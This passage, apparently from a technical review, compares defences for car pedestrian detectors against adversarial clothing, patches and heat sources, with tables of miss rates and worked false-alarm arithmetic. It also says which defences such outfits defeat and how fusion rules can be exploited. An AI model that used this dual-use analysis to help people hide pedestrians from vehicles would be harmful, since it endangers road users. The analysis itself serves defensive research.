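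This makes training slow. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual. The finished detector runs as fast as before, but it often loses some accuracy on ordinary images, because it can no longer rely on features that are useful but easy to manipulate.

The protection also depends on which changes S permits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a detector whose training had allowed each pixel to change by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Printed clothing can change pixels far more than that, but the training still helped at first. When two volunteers in adversarial clothes turned in a circle in front of a colour camera, an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector missed them in 96.1% of frames, compared with 5.5% for the adversarially trained version. The researchers then designed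 new clothes against the trained version, and its miss rate rose to 76.6%.

The physical test did not include ordinary clothes, so it does not show whether the training reduced accuracy on people wearing them. In the digital test, on rendered people in random patterns, the trained detector had an average precision of 93.7%, compared with 88.5% for the ordinary one. The two networks may differ in other ways, so this result does not rule out a loss of accuracy from the training. Zhang and colleagues say that the trained detector is worse at detecting small objects, which is a serious drawback in a car that must find people 50 metres away.

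They knew of no adversarial training method designed specifically for object detectors under physical attack. *PBCAT* (2025) describes such a method and criticises most earlier defences for covering only patches, the simplest kind of physical attack.

### Cleaning the image

An approach that takes less computation is to alter every image slightly, so that a finely tuned pattern stops working but the person remains recognisable. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighbours. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels. These methods are all fast, but total variation minimisation is slower because it searches for a similar image with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels.

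Smoothing works best on fine speckle. For example, a median filter might replace each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 square around it. A single pixel of brightness 200 in an area of brightness 100 then becomes 100, but a block of the same brightness 20 pixels wide loses only its four corner pixels. Designers of physical attacks already avoid speckle, so there is little for the filter to remove. The unified adversarial patch (UAP), which hides a person from both cameras by its outline, is an extreme case because it has no internal pattern. Wei and colleagues say this is why smoothing had little effect on it.

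In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), Wei, Kang and colleagues compared five cleaning methods with their own defence, DIFFender, using only thermal images. They selected 128 images from the LLVIP surveillance collection in which the detector reliably found the person. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv3 missed without an attack, with an insulating patch of optimised shape and position, and with UAP.

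| Defence | No attack | Insulating patch | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Pixel masking | 0.8% | 82.0% | 78.1% |
| Spatial smoothing | 0.8% | 83.6% | 78.9% |
| Bit squeezing | 0.0% | 82.8% | 70.3% |
| JPEG compression | 1.6% | 83.6% | 62.5% |
| Total variation minimisation | 10.2% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| DIFFender | 7.0% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

Total variation minimisation was the best of the five cleaning methods, but it made the detector miss one person in ten even when there was no attack. The other four did little damage to ordinary images but didn't protect the detector much either.

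The thermal tests did not include adaptive attacks, but Wei's team tried them on colour photographs, with networks that name the main object in an image. JPEG compression complicates such an attack because it rounds numbers, so a small change to the pattern has either no effect or a sudden one. The attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating how to improve the pattern. Under one such attack, two networks protected by JPEG compression classified fewer than 1% of the images correctly. Even without an attack, the compression lowered accuracy from 100% to 48.8% for one network and to 85.2% for the other.

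### Finding the patch and removing it

Other defences alter only the part of the image that looks suspicious. Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in a small window that have brightness i. A window with a single brightness has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 16 equally common levels has 4 bits. Adversarial patches tend to be more varied than a coat or a road. Jedi marks the high-entropy regions, uses a small neural network to complete their outline, and fills them in from their surroundings.

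Leaves and printed fabrics can also have high entropy, and a thermal pattern may have very little. A pattern with only two brightness levels has at most 1 bit of entropy, ignoring camera noise. A defence that looks for unusually varied regions could therefore miss the thermal half of an outfit that works against both cameras.

PAD looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and compress differently. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch* (2025), a comparison of patch defences, PAD requires no prior knowledge of the attack and no extra training. However, Zhang and colleagues call it very slow, because the computation it needs grows with the square of that needed for an entropy search.

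NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches instead of people. SAC, another trained defence, marks the patch pixel by pixel, completes its shape and removes it. The performance of both depends on the patches in their training data. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch* provides a broader test set of 94 types of patch from 13 attack methods, but the set includes none of the thermal or visible-thermal attacks described in earlier sections.

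A patch finder can also wrongly flag ordinary clothes as an attack. In the digital test by Zhang and colleagues, SAC lowered the average precision for people wearing random patterns from 88.5% to 48.5%. Jedi and NAPGuard left it almost unchanged.

Jedi's protection varied greatly between adaptive attacks. When Wei and colleagues tested it on colour photographs, a network protected by Jedi kept 67.6% accuracy against one adaptive patch attack but only 20.3% against another. With a different network, the figures were 89.1% and 12.1%.

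### Why a whole outfit is harder to remove

A small patch leaves most of the person uncovered. For example, a patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 10% of a person's 100 × 250 pixel box. After a defence removes the patch, the detector can still use the head, arms and legs. If the pattern covers the shirt and trousers, a defence that correctly removes all of it leaves little more than the head and hands, so the defence itself may cause the detector to miss the person.

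A full adversarial outfit is also harder to detect than a patch. A patch contrasts with the clothing around it and often has a simple shape, which patch detectors learn to recognise. A full outfit has no ordinary clothing around it to contrast with, and it has the outline of a normal garment.

The extra area also helps the attacker, as Zhang and colleagues showed with FNC. This defence works inside the network, capping the unusually large feature values that adversarial patches often produce. Against a patch of the usual size, FNC kept the detector's average precision above 53%, even when the researchers redesigned the patch to defeat it. Without the defence, average precision was 37.3%. A redesigned patch 1.5 times as wide and as high removed FNC's advantage.

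The team's main test covered nine defences. The table gives the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the volunteers in each of two outfits. The team designed one outfit to fool the undefended detector and the other, the "ensemble" outfit, to fool three versions at once: undefended, adversarially trained and protected by FNC.

| Defence | What it does | Outfit for the undefended detector | Ensemble outfit |
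|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Filters varied, high-contrast regions | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS | Suppresses high-contrast regions | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | Finds and fills high-entropy regions | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | Finds and caps unusual features | 92.2% | 94.5% |
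| FNC | Caps large features everywhere | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| SAC | Marks and removes patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |

SAC and NAPGuard made no measurable difference to the detector's rates for any outfit in the study, so they probably did not detect the clothing as a patch.

The team tested only adversarial training and FNC against an outfit designed to defeat them. The ensemble outfit also worked against the other seven defences, although the team had not used them to design it. An attacker may therefore not need to know which defence a car has. An outfit designed specifically against LGS or IDBD might work even better.

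The digital results did not predict the physical ones well. Against the outfit made for the undefended detector, LGS reduced the miss rate on recordings from 96.1% to 28.1%, even though its average precision on rendered images was below 1%. Jedi had the best digital result against the ensemble outfit but only the fifth-best physical one. Zhang and colleagues attribute Jedi's digital success to unrealistic rendering.

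These tests were small and used only a colour camera. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 frames, and all come from two volunteers, mostly filmed from 4 metres. Most defences worked best when the volunteers stood side-on, as a pedestrian crossing in front of a car would. When they were filmed from the front, the ensemble outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

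### Repainting the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images, which lets it generate realistic pictures. Wei and colleagues found that adding noise to the whole image and then using the model to remove both the noise and the adversarial pattern fails against patches. A little noise leaves the patch intact, and enough noise to destroy it also destroys the rest of the scene.

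DIFFender uses the model to locate the patch first. It adds a moderate amount of noise and has the model clean the image twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once without a prompt. The two results differ most where the patch is, probably because the patch is unlike the natural images in the model's training data. In simplified form, the estimated patch area is

M = threshold( (1/m) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ| )

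where aᵢ and bᵢ are the cleaned images with and without the prompt, and m is the number of repetitions, three in these tests. The threshold turns the average difference into a map of patch and background. The software then enlarges the marked area slightly, and the diffusion model repaints it.

To adapt DIFFender to thermal images, the researchers used only ten thermal images to teach the model what such images look like and eight attacked images to tune its prompts. Without this adaptation, the defence itself caused YOLOv3 to miss 42.2% of people when there was no attack. The adaptation reduced this to 7.0%.

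DIFFender has the best reported results against thermal patches. It lowered UAP's success rate from 89.1% to 10.2% against YOLOv3 and from 78.1% to 19.5% against Faster R-CNN. In the physical test, a person wearing the patch and facing the camera went undetected in 19.5% of images with DIFFender and 76.6% without it. At an angle of 30 degrees, the rates were 28.9% with DIFFender and 53.9% without it. Xingxing Wei led the work on both DIFFender and UAP, so an independent test would be valuable.

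A 7% miss rate without an attack is a high price for a car, because almost nobody wears an adversarial patch. Let q be the share of pedestrians who do. With the YOLOv3 results for UAP, running DIFFender on every image reduces the total number of misses only if

78.9% · q > 7.0% · (1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 8%, or one pedestrian in twelve. If only one in 10,000 wore such a patch, the defence would cause nearly 900 misses for each one it prevented. The true cost in a car could be lower, since a second camera might still find some of these people.

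DIFFender could save much of this time by repainting an image only when it finds a patch, as Wei and colleagues suggest, because finding a patch takes one pass through the model and repainting takes many. They describe DIFFender as several times more efficient than cleaning the whole image with a diffusion model, but it may still be too slow. At 50 km/h, a one-second repair would use up 14 of the roughly 21 metres the car needs to stop.

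DIFFender defended well against adaptive attacks on colour photographs. With patches covering 5% of the image, one network was 88.3% and 71.9% accurate against two such attacks, and the other was 94.5% and 85.9% accurate. When a patch covered 15%, accuracy against the first attack fell to 56.6%, still above Jedi's 33.8%. The thermal results come from existing attacks that used small patches, and the study tested neither an adaptive thermal attack nor full-body clothing.

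### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed on a given image. The proof also covers adaptive attacks that stay within the stated limits, such as a maximum patch size.

ObjectSeeker (2023) shows how such a proof can work. It covers different parts of the image in turn and runs an ordinary detector on each partly covered copy. If one of the covers hides the whole patch, the patch cannot affect the detector's result on that copy, whatever its pattern. The defence merges the boxes from all the copies, so the person is still detected if the detector finds them on that copy. This takes more computing time, since with 20 covered copies per frame at ten frames per second, the detector must process 200 extra images every second.

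DetectorGuard (2021) runs the full detector less often. A second network looks for objects in small areas of the image, so a patch can affect only a few of its decisions. If this network finds an object where the main detector reports no box, the system raises an alarm. This guarantees that an attacker cannot hide a certified object without triggering the alarm. A car would still need a rule for responding to alarms, and an attacker might set off false ones to make the car brake.

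Neither guarantee is likely to help against adversarial clothing, because a cover that hides the entire outfit also hides the person from the detector.

MMCert (2024) extends certification to models with several types of input, such as two cameras. It draws many small random samples of pixels from each input, runs the model on each set of samples and takes a majority vote. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most samples contain none of them. For n pixels, of which the attacker has changed e, a sample of k pixels is clean with a probability of about

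(1 − e/n)^k

With two 640 × 480 pixel camera images and a sample of 200 pixels from each, both samples are clean about 88% of the time if the attacker has changed 100 pixels in each image, so the majority is safe. A person in adversarial clothing 15 metres away might fill 5,400 pixels in each image. Both samples would then be clean less than 0.1% of the time, and the proof would guarantee nothing. The MMCert paper reports tests on road segmentation and emotion recognition, not on pedestrian detection.

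### Tests against visible-thermal attacks

The UAP and CamoShift studies both tested defences on visible and thermal images together, but only digitally. The CamoShift study, whose attack moves a target in the thermal image, used aerial pictures of vehicles.

| Attack | Defence | ASR without defence | ASR with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | Spatial smoothing | 73.3% | 64.2% |
| UAP | Adversarial training | 73.3% | 50.0% |
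| CamoShift | Input purification | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| CamoShift | Feature denoising | 78.4% | 73.3% |
| CamoShift | Adversarial training | 78.4% | 52.1% |

Adversarial training prevented about a third of the successful attacks in both studies. On the 120 image pairs in the UAP test, it reduced successful attacks from 88 to 60, while smoothing reduced them to 77. Cleaning the images had even less effect on CamoShift, perhaps because much of that attack comes from shifting the vehicle's position, which a filter that removes suspicious texture does not correct.

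Neither study reports how the defences affected ordinary detection, and neither describes an adaptive attack. CamoShift's success rate without a defence, 78.4%, matches that of a pattern Zhu and colleagues designed on another detector, COMO. A pattern designed on YOLOv8, the detector being tested, succeeded 88.9% of the time. The defences therefore seem to have been tested against a weaker attack than the best one available. The UAP search needs only a detector's scores, so an attacker could run it against a defended detector, but Wei and colleagues do not say whether they tried this.

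Lowering the confidence threshold is a simpler defence that requires no new software. In the CamoShift study, the attack still succeeded against COMO more than 56% of the time at a threshold of 0.3. A threshold that low would also produce more false detections.

Zhu and colleagues tested their 2026 clothing, which deceives both visible and thermal cameras, against the broadest set of defences: adversarial training, total variation minimisation, bit squeezing, JPEG compression, pixel masking, PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi. Each had some effect, but the attack success rate remained at 70% or higher. The main paper does not give separate figures for each defence or state whether the team redesigned the clothing to defeat them. If it did not, an adaptive attack could succeed more often.

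The 70% figure probably comes from rendered images, because on recordings of real people the clothing fooled the independent detectors less than 65% of the time even without a defence. On rendered images the clothing succeeded almost every time, so the most effective defence prevented at most about 30% of the attacks. The effect on real recordings could be larger or smaller, as the LGS results show.

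None of these tests used a defence designed for a fused visible-thermal detector, and such defences appear to be rare. In the CamoShift paper, Zhu's team calls for research on fusion methods that can withstand shifts between the two images. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' repairs to thermal image processing protect against heat sources but not clothing. DIFFender can repair either a visible or a thermal image, but it treats each one separately. If it repainted a torso as a coat in one image and as background in the other, it could create a new mismatch between the fused detector's two inputs.

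## Can the sensors be made to check each other?

A consistency check compares two descriptions of the scene that should match and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount. The planner then decides whether to slow down. The descriptions can come from different sensors, different moments, or both. A defence that cleans or repaints a single image doesn't use this extra information. Because the check tests for the effects of an attack, engineers don't have to know in advance what the shirt or heat source will look like.

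### What the software compares

The simplest check for a visible and a thermal camera is to match each box from one camera with a box at about the same place in the other. The check must allow for the gap between the lenses and for small differences in timing, which together can shift a walking person 10 metres away by about 20 pixels in Jobert's thermal camera. A tolerance that wide prevents constant alarms but misses small manipulations. Lidar and radar add distances to the comparison, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for camera-radar systems.

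Checks over time need only one sensor. *PerceMon* (2021), which describes a system for monitoring perception software as it runs, gives two example rules. The first is that an object detected with high confidence, away from the edges of the image, must also have been there in the previous frame. The second is that an object's boxes in successive frames must overlap by more than 30%. The first rule would flag a false pedestrian who suddenly appears in the middle of the road, but also a real one who steps out from behind a van. Detectors also often lose an object for a frame or two without any attack.

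Predicting an object's motion makes the comparison more precise. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects in a lidar's point cloud with those expected from earlier motion. Attacks that continue over many frames are harder to catch because a false object that moves plausibly matches what its earlier motion predicts. The researchers left these attacks to future work.

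To ignore brief errors, *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes an alarm that waits until an inconsistency has outlasted the tracker's memory. In simplified form, the alarm goes off if

Dᵢ > θ for each of the last R frames

where Dᵢ measures the inconsistency in frame i, θ is the permitted limit, and R is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps a lost object. With Baidu Apollo's setting of six frames, at ten frames per second, the car learns of the problem after 0.6 seconds at the earliest. At 50 km/h it has travelled 8 metres by then.

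Engineers can also train a network to recognise consistent images instead of writing rules. The detector in *AD²* takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, and learns consistency between cameras and over time together. Consistency between a visible and a thermal camera would be harder to learn, because their images of the same person differ so much in ordinary use.

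### Does the object move like a pedestrian?

The best-tested checks compare an object's label with its behaviour. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a small neural network that classifies an object using only the sequence of boxes around it. A pedestrian's box is tall and narrow and usually drifts towards the edge of the picture as the car approaches, while the box around a car in front stays near the centre. PercepGuard raises an alarm if its class differs from the detector's. It needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second.

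PhySense (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the same purpose but uses more evidence. It estimates each object's three-dimensional size, surface texture, motion and interactions with other objects, then combines these estimates in a statistical model that covers several frames. It can also suggest the correct label, and did so for at least 98% of the misclassified objects in the main tests. Without the size estimate, this share fell to 70%. PhySense takes 0.037 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre.

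Both systems target misclassification, such as a pattern that makes a detector label a car as a person. The table gives the main results, where a false alarm is an alarm about an object that the detector had labelled correctly.

| System and test | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, recorded drives | 99.6% to 100% | 5% |
| PercepGuard, recorded drives, adaptive attacks | 85.7% to 98.7% | 5% |
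| PercepGuard with speed data, simulated drives, adaptive attacks | 99.4% | about 8% |
| PercepGuard, retested by Yu and colleagues | 95.9% | 23.3% |
| PhySense, nuScenes recordings | 99.7% to 100% | about 5% |
| PhySense, KITTI recordings | 100% | 0% |

Man and colleagues summarise results from two different tests together: 5% false alarms in recorded drives without speed data, and 99% detection of adaptive attacks in simulated drives with it. Speed data helps because an attacker can change the shape of a box more easily than its motion, and a pedestrian can't keep pace with a car travelling at 50 km/h. When the attacker could also falsify the car's speed reading, detection fell to 85%.

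PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks in tests with real vehicles, in which a monitor or projector displayed images and adversarial patterns on the back of a vehicle. It missed two attacks in which both vehicles were moving at about 3 km/h, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

The same principle might expose the silhouettes that heat sources leave in a thermal camera, since these stay fixed in the image while the car drives. But PercepGuard's tests used ordinary cameras.

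Other groups got weaker results with PercepGuard. Yu and colleagues found that it often classified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles, partly because missing frames made objects seem to jump and so appear faster than they were. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack caused cars to be classified as pedestrians. Both groups were promoting a rival defence, but a false-alarm rate of 23.3% on different data is still a reason not to rely on the original 5%.

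PercepGuard did much worse when the attack moved the boxes subtly and left the label unchanged. It flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024). In *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on cameras that follow a single target, it detected 2.8% of attacks on average. That is below its 5% false alarm rate on ordinary drives, although FlyTrap's simpler scenes also produced fewer false alarms.

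An attacker who knows about a check cannot always beat it. Against PhySense, 12% of the patterns from the best adaptive strategy got past the check at least once, compared with 7% from the second and none from the third. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether a tracked object has the right component parts, and reports that adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on trackers.

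None of this protects a person the detector misses. Man and colleagues point out that an undetected object has no boxes to analyse, and suggest checking the camera against a different sensor such as lidar. Few such defences exist. Khan and colleagues' 2026 review of attacks lists the lack of defences that check whether sensors agree among the main gaps in the field.

### Brake for either camera or only for both?

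A car with independent detectors also needs a rule for what to do when only one of them detects a person. In the earlier example, the visible detector misses 40% of pedestrians at night and the thermal detector misses 10%. Suppose also that on an empty road, the visible detector reports a false person 2% of the time and the thermal detector 1%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the detectors' errors as independent.

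| Situation | Brake if either reports a person | Brake only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian, no attack | 4% missed | 46% missed |
| Empty road, no attack | 3% false braking | 0.02% false braking |
| Attack hides every pedestrian from the thermal camera | 40% missed | 100% missed |
| Attack always puts a false person in the thermal image | 100% false braking | 2% false braking |

If the car brakes when either camera detects a pedestrian, it is harder for an attacker to hide someone, but anyone with a suitable heat source can stop the car. Requiring both cameras to agree makes false stops harder to cause, but an attacker can then hide a pedestrian by fooling just one camera. Even without an attack, this rule would miss nearly half of all pedestrians in this example, so it is hardly a serious option for a car at night.

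No rule for combining two yes-or-no answers can avoid this choice. If only the thermal camera reports a person, the car may be approaching a real pedestrian in dark clothes or a heat source that imitates one, and it has to respond the same way to both. To tell them apart, it needs further evidence, such as the object's movement or a measurement from a third sensor.

If the car also had a lidar detector that missed 10% of pedestrians, it could brake when at least two of the three detectors found a person. With no attack, it would miss 8.2% of pedestrians. If an attack hid everyone from the thermal camera, both remaining detectors would have to find the person, and the car would miss 46%. A majority vote protects against one corrupted sensor only if the other two work well, and the visible camera often doesn't work well at night.

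### Disagreement in the dark

The same weakness makes disagreement a poor sign of an attack at night. With the miss rates above, exactly one detector finds the pedestrian in

(0.40 × 0.90) + (0.60 × 0.10) = 42%

of ordinary encounters. If an attack hides the person from the thermal camera, the detectors disagree whenever the visible one works, which is 60% of the time. A disagreement is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with the attack as without it. If the visible detector missed just 5% of pedestrians by day, the detectors would disagree in 14% of ordinary encounters and 95% of attacked ones. The same alarm would then be nearly seven times as likely with an attack.

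False pedestrians are harder to catch by comparing the sensors. A real pedestrian beyond the headlights appears as a warm figure in the thermal image with nothing visible in the colour image, and finding that pedestrian is the reason for fitting a thermal camera. A check that treated this combination as suspicious would discount the thermal camera's detections when they were most useful.

Even a much better check would raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that one encounter in a million involves an attack, that the check detects every attack, and that it raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary encounters. These figures are invented too, since nobody knows how common such attacks are. In a million encounters, the check would raise one correct alarm and about 10,000 false ones. The probability that any particular alarm indicates an attack is

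0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000. At PercepGuard's rate of 5%, there would be about 50,000 false alarms for each attack. Since the imaginary check already catches every attack, only fewer false alarms could improve these odds. To get one false alarm per attack, engineers would have to reduce the rate to one in a million. PhySense raised no false alarms on the KITTI recordings, but a test with about 5,200 objects is far too small to show a rate that low.

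Requiring two different checks to agree would reduce false alarms if their errors were independent. Two checks with false-alarm rates of 1% would then both go off in one ordinary encounter in 10,000. If one encounter in a million were an attack, that would still be 100 false alarms per attack. But fog or a dirty lens can set off both checks at once, so their errors are not fully independent.

### Slowing down without knowing the cause

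The base-rate argument is a strong objection to treating every alarm as an attack, for example by ignoring the suspicious sensor or stopping in the road, but a much weaker objection to driving more carefully. Whether a disagreement comes from a shirt, a warm wall or a failing camera, the car's information about what is ahead is less reliable than usual. Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning about the object instead of an instruction to ignore it.

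A small reduction in speed can determine whether a car stops in time. A car that needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h needs only 14 from 40 km/h. If the detectors first agree on a pedestrian 15 metres away, the car can stop in time only at the lower speed.

Gentle slowing also limits the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a car slows from 50 to 40 km/h and the driver behind does the same 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by

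2.8 m/s × 1.5 s ≈ 4 metres

which is safe if they started 14 metres apart. Hard braking to a stop would have caused a rear-end collision at that distance, as in the earlier example of a false pedestrian.

The planner can respond more strongly as evidence builds. It might first slow the car and keep the object in the tracker for longer, then brake hard if lidar or radar also measures something in the lane, or if the object stays in the car's path until the last safe moment to brake. An attacker could still use a heat source to slow the car, but that does less damage than making it stop.

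In the invented night example, 42% of ordinary pedestrians cause a disagreement between the sensors, so a car that slowed for each one would move very slowly through a busy street. It makes more sense to slow only for people in or near the car's path, since any car should be careful around them anyway.

### Fusion that can lose a sensor

A fused detector has no separate lists of boxes to compare, so engineers have to build tolerance for a bad sensor into the network itself. One method is random sensor dropout, in which the training software sometimes blanks out a whole input. Rathinam and colleagues used it when they removed each camera's image in 10% of training cases. In general form, the objective is

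min over θ: E_(x,y) E_m [ L( f_θ(m_V · x_V, m_T · x_T), y ) ]

where x_V and x_T are the visible and thermal images, y is the correct answer, and m_V and m_T are randomly set to 1 or 0 to keep or remove an image. The loss L is high when the detector f is wrong. To keep it low, the network has to find a person with either camera alone.

This works for a dead camera, but an attacked camera still produces an image. The network may learn to recognise a blank image and switch to the other camera, which doesn't help when the thermal image looks normal except for the missing pedestrian. If it instead learns to report a person whenever either image contains one, it behaves like the rule of braking when either camera detects a pedestrian, and becomes easier to fool with a false one.

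Reliability weighting handles partial failures by giving less weight to the sensor with the greater uncertainty. For two distance estimates, a standard formula is

d = (d₁ / σ₁² + d₂ / σ₂²) / (1 / σ₁² + 1 / σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the uncertainties. In the earlier example, with the camera's 30 metres (give or take 3) and the radar's 20 (give or take 0.5), the combined estimate is 20.3 metres. The camera's error hardly matters because its stated uncertainty is large. If the radar were wrong but equally confident, though, the combined estimate would follow the radar. Weighting therefore works against blur, noise and darkness, which software can measure, and works badly against an attack that produces a clear but false signal. In the lens-reflection tests by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, the network that could choose between cameras reported a false pedestrian 98% of the time.

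The network can also estimate how reliable each input is by comparing it with the others. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, showed that an attack on one input could override correct information from the others, including in object detection. They trained a fusion network to identify the inconsistent input and use features only from the rest. They reported much better resistance to such attacks with no loss of accuracy on ordinary data. The method assumes that only one source is corrupted and that the others provide enough evidence to identify it. With only a visible and a thermal camera, a mismatch alone cannot show which one is wrong.

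### How training for one sensor can weaken another

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training often did harm when they used it to strengthen a fused camera-lidar detector against single-sensor attacks.

The researchers built four versions of the detector YOLOv4: one for camera images, one for lidar data converted into depth maps, and two that fused both. The early-fusion version added the lidar data to the image as extra channels. The other fused version had a separate branch for each sensor and joined their features. The researchers call this late fusion, but most of this field would call it mid fusion because it joins features rather than finished bounding boxes. All four versions detected cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

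Without attacks, early fusion had a mean average precision of 0.361 on 202 test scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, compared with 0.350 for mid fusion, 0.322 for the camera-only detector and 0.238 for the lidar-only one. Fusion also held up better when the researchers attacked one sensor by changing pixel values or moving lidar points. Early fusion clearly did best when they altered the whole image, but the two fusion designs were nearly equal under the other attacks.

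The team then trained the detectors on white-box camera attacks that could make small changes anywhere in the image. Early fusion's precision on ordinary Waymo scenes dropped from 0.361 to 0.200. Early fusion also became less resistant to camera attacks, except for the very strong ones that defeated every version. Mid fusion gained some resistance, but only to attacks on the whole image.

The training also made both fused designs much more vulnerable to attacks on the lidar, which it had not covered. Training against lidar attacks usually made the designs more vulnerable to camera attacks too, though less severely. Wang and colleagues call these effects cross-channel externalities. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on corrupted images learns to rely more on the lidar, so false lidar data does more damage.

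Attacks confined to the boxes around cars worked better for training than attacks on the whole scene, and they are closer to what someone could do with a real object. The table gives precision on ordinary scenes from another driving dataset, KITTI.

| Training attacks | Early fusion | Mid fusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Camera, whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 |
| Camera, cars only | 0.441 | 0.422 |
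| Lidar, all points | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| Lidar, cars only | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| Both sensors, whole scene | 0.424 | 0.405 |
| Both sensors, cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 |

Every kind of adversarial training reduced ordinary precision, but the size of the loss differed a lot between the two datasets. Training on whole-image attacks reduced early fusion's precision by 14% on KITTI and 45% on Waymo. The researchers nevertheless describe their results on the two datasets as highly consistent.

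Training against attacks on both sensors at once avoided some of the damage, but it is a modest improvement at best. Early fusion became somewhat more resistant to attacks on the whole image or the whole point cloud. But mid fusion was still weaker against camera attacks than it had been before any adversarial training, and both designs became weaker against lidar attacks confined to cars.

The study used digital attacks and a fast version of adversarial training lasting 25 rounds. It did not include a thermal camera or report separate results for pedestrians. Still, engineers who train a visible-thermal detector against printed clothing should retest it with heat sources, because the training could make it depend more on the thermal image.

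### When both cameras are wrong in the same way

All checks between sensors need a disagreement to detect, and clothing that hides a person from both cameras may not leave one. In the physical test by Zhu and colleagues, the visible detector missed the wearer in 61.2% of images and the thermal detector in 64.4%. If both missed the wearer in a share j of the images, exactly one missed the wearer in

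61.2% + 64.4% − 2j

of them. Since j lies between 25.6% and 61.2%, the detectors disagreed in somewhere between 3.2% and 74.4% of images. A car that brakes for either camera would already have braked in those cases. In the images where both failed, the two empty results matched perfectly.

A lidar could expose this false agreement unless the object deceives it too. Khan and colleagues warn that attacks which keep camera and lidar data consistent are harder to detect, and cite the false lidar points that Hallyburton and colleagues placed to match a camera's view. Software that tracks pedestrians over time could also detect when one suddenly vanishes from the middle of the road. But the outfit that Zhou, Chan and colleagues designed to fool a single camera hid its wearer from start to finish in 39.6% of physical clips, and in those clips the software would never have started tracking the wearer.
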